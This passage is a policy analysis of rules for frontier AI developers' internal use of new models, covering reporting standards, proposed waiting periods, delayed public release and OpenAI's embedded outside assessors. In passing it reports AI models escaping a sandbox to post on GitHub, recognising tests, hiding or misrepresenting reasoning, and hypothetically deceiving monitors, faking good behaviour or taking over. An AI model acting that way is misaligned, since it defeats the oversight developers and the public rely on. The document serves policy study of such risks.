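Delaney and colleagues wrote a reporting standard to specify what these laws leave to developers. They want a risk report whenever a developer gives staff a substantially more capable or riskier model. The standard covers a system if it poses a higher risk than anything the developer has released, perhaps because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or comes from a new kind of training that makes misalignment harder to rule out.

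Under the standard, developers should send regulators a full update within 14 days if the new system significantly undermines the company's previous argument for safety. For Mythos Preview, counting from the start of staff access, the deadline would have been 10 March 2026, four weeks before Anthropic published its analysis. Quarterly reports would catch small changes that add up. Developers should also include the strongest arguments against their own conclusions, and put details of their defences against insiders in a confidential annex.

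This would be much better than a summary every three months. But agents can still do a lot of work in 14 days, and a report due by then would sometimes have to rely on unfinished tests. The standard is mainly a way to inform regulators quickly.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock and Mehta, 2026) offers a framework that developers could use for both public system cards and private reports to regulators. Dividing the information this way makes sense, because the date when staff first got access to a model could usually be public, but a precise account of what its monitors miss would help anyone trying to evade them.

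The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, wants safeguards as well as reports. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) argues that these safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. SB 53 partly meets this demand by requiring developers to address internal use, but it lets them choose the safeguards.

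### A model that staff use for six weeks

Suppose a large developer that has signed the EU Code gives a new model to 300 engineers on 1 February 2027, when New York's law is also in effect. It makes its capability determination six weeks later, on 15 March, and releases the model in the United States and Europe on 22 March. It sent its last quarterly summary to California on 15 January.

| Rule | When staff start, 1 February | During the six weeks | By release, 22 March |
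|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | If the use is extensive, a review of whatever assessments exist, as the framework describes | Compliance with the framework; weight security; incident reports | A transparency report with summaries of the risk assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same review | Largely the same framework duties | Probably the same kind of report |
| EU AI Act | No clear duty to assess risk | Disputed while use is purely internal | Evaluation and reduction of systemic risks |
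| EU Code of Practice | Light tests, if the developer made staff access a trigger | Light tests at any other triggers it chose | A full assessment and a report on the model, including how the company has used it |
| Delaney and colleagues' standard (not law) | A new argument for the safety of internal use | A full report to regulators by 15 February | Another report if the risks have changed |

The next summary to California is due on 15 April, 73 days after staff got the model and a month after the determination. If an agent deceives the developer's monitors in late February, and this materially increases catastrophic risk, the developer must report it to California within 15 days of discovering the deception, but doesn't have to withdraw the model.

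One sentence in the company's legal framework could change this outcome. If the company promised there that staff wouldn't use a new model until its capability determination, it breaks SB 53 on 1 February. It isn't clear whether six weeks of use by 300 people would count as one violation or many. If the company promised only to review the available evidence before extensive use, it can comply by reviewing that evidence on the morning of 1 February and giving the engineers access in the afternoon.

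## Should staff have to wait before using a new model?

By the end of November 2026, people had proposed compulsory waits of about ten days and of several months. The shorter wait would be a small burden on a developer and would give its testers time they often haven't had. The longer wait, by contrast, would mainly slow AI research.

### Ten days from a filed fingerprint

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, Anna Wang (2026) proposes that everyone inside a company be limited to using a checkpoint for safety testing until a fixed number of days after the company files the checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short code calculated from the exact weights. The auditor can't reconstruct the model from it, but any change to the weights changes the hash, so the company can't later pass off a newer checkpoint as the one it filed.

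A legislature would set the minimum wait, starting at 10 calendar days and possibly rising to 90. Wang expects longer waits to become necessary because more capable models have problems that take longer to find, such as those that appear only in swarms of agents or over very long tasks.

The rule covers a whole family of models as soon as any checkpoint in it is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. It also sets an absolute floor to exempt harmless models. Somebody still has to judge whether a new model is substantially more capable, which brings back some of the circularity in the companies' own frameworks. To address this, Wang proposes penalizing a developer that claims a family isn't covered and later finds that it is.

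In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one named checkpoint early, and only to respond to a specific incident. Wang gives the example of a developer that needs a newly trained, corrected model to stop the harm one of its other models is doing. Afterwards, the legislature or a standards body would confirm or revoke the permission.

In the invented calendar, the company would file checkpoint A's hash on 9 March, and the engineers would get the checkpoint on 19 March instead of 13 March. They would get B on 2 April and could use C from 9 April, earlier than they switched to it. Any late fix to C's weights would need a new filing, though. The capability determination would still come on 15 April, so staff would use checkpoints without one for 27 days instead of 33.

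The rule requires only that staff wait a fixed number of days, whatever the testers have found by then. Wang notes that the wait could instead last until the developer meets some condition, and the natural condition would be finishing the determination. A fixed wait is easier for an outsider to check, and nobody can shorten it by rushing the tests.

Wang leaves several details open, including the size of the penalty and the deadline for reviewing an emergency permission. She also treats the start of the clock as adjustable. It could run from the first checkpoint, the final one, or any checkpoint similar enough to the one staff end up using.

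If every checkpoint needs its own wait, staff keep using the worse version while one with better safety training is held back. A strict ten-day wait for each checkpoint could have kept Anthropic's staff on the more reckless early versions of Claude Mythos Preview ten days longer each time the company improved the model, unless the company withdrew those versions.

### How long does useful testing take?

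Ten days is short by the standards of outside evaluation. Under the EU's Code of Practice, quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, and ten calendar days contain six to eight business days. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release and spent three of them actively evaluating it.

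A ten-day wait is still much longer than the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. It allows time for automated tests, some of the quicker expert assessments, and agent sessions lasting several days. Long sessions matter because some failures take time to develop. OpenAI's long-running research model, for example, took an hour to find the vulnerability it used to break out of its sandbox and post its work on GitHub.

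Extra testing time helps less if the model behaves differently in tests. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), safety testers found that about half the time, Astra recognised that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe. Ten more days of the same tests wouldn't have settled that, though testers could use the time to build tests that look more like ordinary work.

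### What staff would lose

The cost of a wait depends on how fast models improve. A common measure is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the doubling time for task length at roughly four months, or about 120 days. If progress is smooth and staff always use the newest model they are allowed to, then a wait of w days leaves them with a model that can handle a fraction

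2^(−w/120)

of the newest model's task length. The last column in the table assumes that the newest model can handle tasks that take a person 16 hours.

| Wait | Who proposes it | Share of the newest model's task length | Task length available to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | Wang, as a starting point | 94% | 15.1 hours |
| 14 days | Anthropic, for its own models | 92% | 14.8 hours |
| 60 days | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the lower figure for a law | 71% | 11.3 hours |
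| 90 days | Amodei's higher figure, and Wang's possible later one | 59% | 9.5 hours |
| 270 days | AI Futures Project | 21% | 3.4 hours |

If task length doubled every three months instead, staff under the 90-day wait would be using a model that can complete tasks half as long as the newest model can, and under the 270-day wait, about an eighth as long.

Real models arrive in steps, so a company that finishes a new one every four months would be a full generation behind for 10 days in every 120 under Wang's initial rule, and up to date the rest of the time. A model with half the task length also doesn't make its users half as productive, because much of their work is short tasks that both models can do. The table probably overstates the loss for an engineer who asks for one function at a time, and may understate it for a team that wants agents to run experiments all weekend.

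### Blocking all use, or only AI research

The proposals with longer waits would block less of what staff do. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, briefly discusses a rule under which only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier could conduct AI research or assist with it. Under that wording, a new model could still help the company's lawyers or accountants, but an engineer couldn't ask it for a training script, since that would be assisting with AI research.

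In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) lists speed limits among five principles for legislation. The limits are meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Häggström (2026) quotes the details in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

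Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this as an experiment. It applies only to models that advance the frontier and only to research aimed at making future models more capable, so employees can use a new model for anything else from the first day. The rule lasts four days longer than Wang's but offers much less protection against a new model deleting colleagues' jobs or publishing confidential files.

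A narrower rule makes more sense if the worry is that an untested model could corrupt its successor. It would keep code written by the new model out of the next training run for the first two weeks, without disrupting the rest of the company.

The scope also affects whether staff or customers get a model first. With a 90-day wait in the invented calendar, staff couldn't use checkpoint C until 28 June, two months after customers got it, unless the law delayed its release too. That order seems odd if the purpose is to protect the public from an untested model, but less so if the most dangerous use of a model is AI research inside the company that built it.

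### Would a wait slow AI down?

Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) put Amodei's proposal into the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI could speed up its own development. They found that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in almost every field) by 126 days, well short of a year or two, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

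The delays are small because researchers keep using the best model they already have, which is only slightly behind. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A wait takes away only the help that the newest model would add. If every day of waiting caused about two days of delay, as in the 60-day case, a company would have to wait about six months each time to cause a year's delay.

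These figures come from a single model of a process nobody has observed, so their exact values deserve little weight. The reasoning behind them is fairly robust, though, and it also applies to short waits. If the previous AI model is nearly as good as the new one, staff lose little by using it for another ten days, and the company's research slows only slightly. Supporters of a short wait therefore have to justify it by what testers learn in that time.

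Häggström, who wants the companies to stop altogether, gets a similarly small number from a simpler calculation. He supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. If all progress stopped during each 14-day wait, the rule would delay that point by 84 days. He finds this so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. His criticism seems right if the rule is meant to slow AI down, but it doesn't count against using the wait to inspect a model before it starts work on the next one.

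### Objections to making staff wait

OpenAI's argument that limited, monitored use reveals what tests miss also applies here. A ten-day wait delays those discoveries without preventing them, and it gives testers a chance to first catch the failures that can appear without hundreds of users.

The objection is much stronger against a 90-day wait, because Anthropic relied on staff use to judge whether Mythos Preview could automate research. A long wait would need an exception to be workable, such as one for supervised trials with a small group of researchers, which could arguably count as safety testing under Wang's wording.

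Safety researchers need to study the newest model, which Wang's rule allows, but they also want it to write their code and run their experiments, which the rule doesn't clearly allow. Anthropic's version exempts alignment, security and safety work entirely, but safety work is hard to separate from product work. For example, training a model to follow long instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides for itself which projects qualify. For a ten-day wait, Wang's narrower exemption seems better, because safety researchers would lose only about 6% of the newest model's task length. Over nine months they would lose most of it, and they would have a good case for the wider exemption.

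Developers might also save fewer checkpoints if each one caused a delay. This is partly why Wang rejected a rule that would stop the company from training the next checkpoint during the wait. She also thought that better training methods would accumulate during the delay and could then produce a sudden jump in capabilities, so her rule lets training continue.

Because training can continue during the wait, the rule may even encourage companies to file checkpoints often. Filing a checkpoint's hash takes almost no effort and starts the waiting period, so a company that filed one every day would always have a ten-day-old model to give its staff. It could hardly test all of those checkpoints properly, and a wait achieves little if nobody examines the model. The auditor would need some evidence of testing as well as the filing date.

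A wait before staff use also would not have prevented some of 2026's worst incidents, because it would let training and testing continue. The attack on Hugging Face began in an evaluation, and the model that reached the internet on 20 September was in training.

Companies worry most that their rivals may not wait. 80,000 Hours argues that a developer that holds back risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its competitors, so no developer wants to be the first to wait. It points out that OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its own safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Amodei wants the law to impose the 60-to-90-day wait on all developers, and hasn't committed Anthropic to it on its own.

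A national law would make domestic rivals wait too, but not foreign ones. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has a big enough lead over China, and enough other ways to slow it down, to take reasonable precautions. The objection also weakens quickly as the wait gets shorter. A company is unlikely to lose a race because its staff spend ten days using a model that can handle tasks 94% as long as the newest model can, and Anthropic evidently thought it could wait 14 days even if its rivals didn't.

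Outsiders would also need a way to tell whether a company had waited. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for its recent delays, including its decision to postpone its next pretraining run from November to January. Filing a hash of each checkpoint would partly solve this, because a hash proves that a checkpoint existed on a given date, but it can't show that engineers are using another checkpoint that the company never filed.

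### Holding back release while staff carry on

Many people would rather delay public release than internal use. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) makes this case by comparing AI models to medicines. Laboratories constantly develop compounds that could be dangerous, and regulators control which ones reach pharmacies. AI companies could likewise keep developing more advanced models and be more careful about when they make them widely available.

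But unlike a compound in a laboratory, a model in staff use may help to design the next model and may have access to the developer's computers. For this reason, METR object to treating undeployed systems as completely safe.

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* goes further, arguing that delaying only the public release can increase the danger. In its scenario, a company uses a model internally to automate AI research, and that model builds a stronger successor, which the company eventually releases. If the successor can take over and has goals that lead it to do so, the catastrophe happens after release, but those goals came from the model that did the research. By the time anyone considers whether to release the successor, it may be able to fake good behavior in tests, outmanoeuvre the people trying to hold it back, or escape, so the time to intervene was when the company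 first used the earlier model for research.

Delaying public release does nothing about that moment, and it widens the gap between what the company has and what everyone else has seen. Governments and the public then know less about what AI can do and have less time to react. Power becomes concentrated in the company with the unreleased model, and outside safety researchers have to work with weaker tools. The post recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows down development and internal use. In a footnote, it suggests that models close to automating AI research be released publicly before the company uses them for that research, an unusual order that a 90-day internal wait could produce.

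The post also gives several reasons to doubt its own conclusion:

- Delaying release probably does reduce misuse in the short term, especially for biological weapons, where defence is harder than in cybersecurity.
- A public model helps competitors with their own AI research, which the post calls plausibly the biggest downside of release.
- A delay to release might be a useful first step towards delaying internal use.

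The author is "far from confident" that rules delaying release do more harm than good. The argument depends heavily on AI research becoming largely automated. If a model is an ordinary coding assistant that also knows a lot about viruses, holding back its release is sensible, and staff use adds little danger. The argument is stronger against laws such as SB 53, whose publication deadline depends on release. A company that finds publication burdensome can delay the model's release without losing any of its value for research.

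Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. Her sources were more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates. They described arguments about whether to keep frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them, and about whether to train new ones at all. Some also said the newest models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it.

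Readers can't check these claims or tell how many employees "many" means, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. In response, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models.

If the sources are right that the models are hard to control in tests, it makes little sense to withhold them from the public but let staff use them. Staff use would give the models access to the company's own code.

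### Widening access in steps

A company can also widen access gradually as evidence comes in, rather than on a fixed date. OpenAI does this in its three-stage November process. During the research stage, it also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox, to test whether the restrictions would hold against a model that strong.

Giving staff access in steps works better than setting a fixed wait. A harmless update can move through the steps quickly, while a model that does badly in its tests can be held at one step for months. A fixed wait would make both available after the same delay. Anthropic may be moving toward access in steps, since The Straits Times reports that it has pushed back the "full" internal deployment of a frontier model.

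The weakness of expanding access in steps is that the company decides when the evidence is good enough, often while its own engineers are asking for the model. Steps work well combined with a required minimum wait. A law could require ten days of testing before anyone other than the testers uses a new model, and the company could then start with a small group and limited permissions. The wait would protect the testers' time even when the company is in a hurry, and the steps would limit the risk from anything the testers hadn't finished checking.

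### OpenAI's four outside assessors

Outside evaluators working within a company could check whether it widens staff access to a new model only when the evidence supports it. In September Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a permanent team of evaluators access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help to assess models and the processes that train them, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

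On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase. ITPro and thezvi describe what each will do.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | A second, broader study of monitoring is agreed only in principle |
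| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks; can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some lessons |

The assessors can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible, depending on what they need. Outside testers usually get far less access.

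Apollo's assignment is the most relevant to staff use, because one of the four claims it will test is that models haven't tried to subvert safeguards during internal use. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. These terms are reasonable for a company with secrets to protect, but they may keep damaging information that an employee reveals from reaching the public.

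Critics argue that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that the pilots are short, the assessors have no access to Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment and asked to analyse internal incidents, but got only one training run. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, calls METR's scope extremely narrow but considers the agreements a reasonable first step.

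The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October regard the announcement as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. The three have a dispute with the company, but the published terms support their main point, since an employee doesn't normally need a new agreement for each question.

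OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under September's voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence and begin a longer programme. It also says there is no standard yet for how embedded assessments should work. Anthropic also agreed in October to an assessment by METR, but thezvi thinks neither company has given the full access it promised. He suspects that protecting intellectual property makes such access expensive and annoying even for a company with nothing to hide.

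None of the four assignments includes checking when OpenAI's staff first get a new model or whether the safety review came first. Transluce may come closest in early 2027, when it hopes to learn how test results affect release decisions. Checking a waiting period would require much less access than any of these assignments. An auditor with a list of filed hashes could make unannounced visits, calculate the hash of the model the company's internal tools were running that day, and look up when the company filed that hash.
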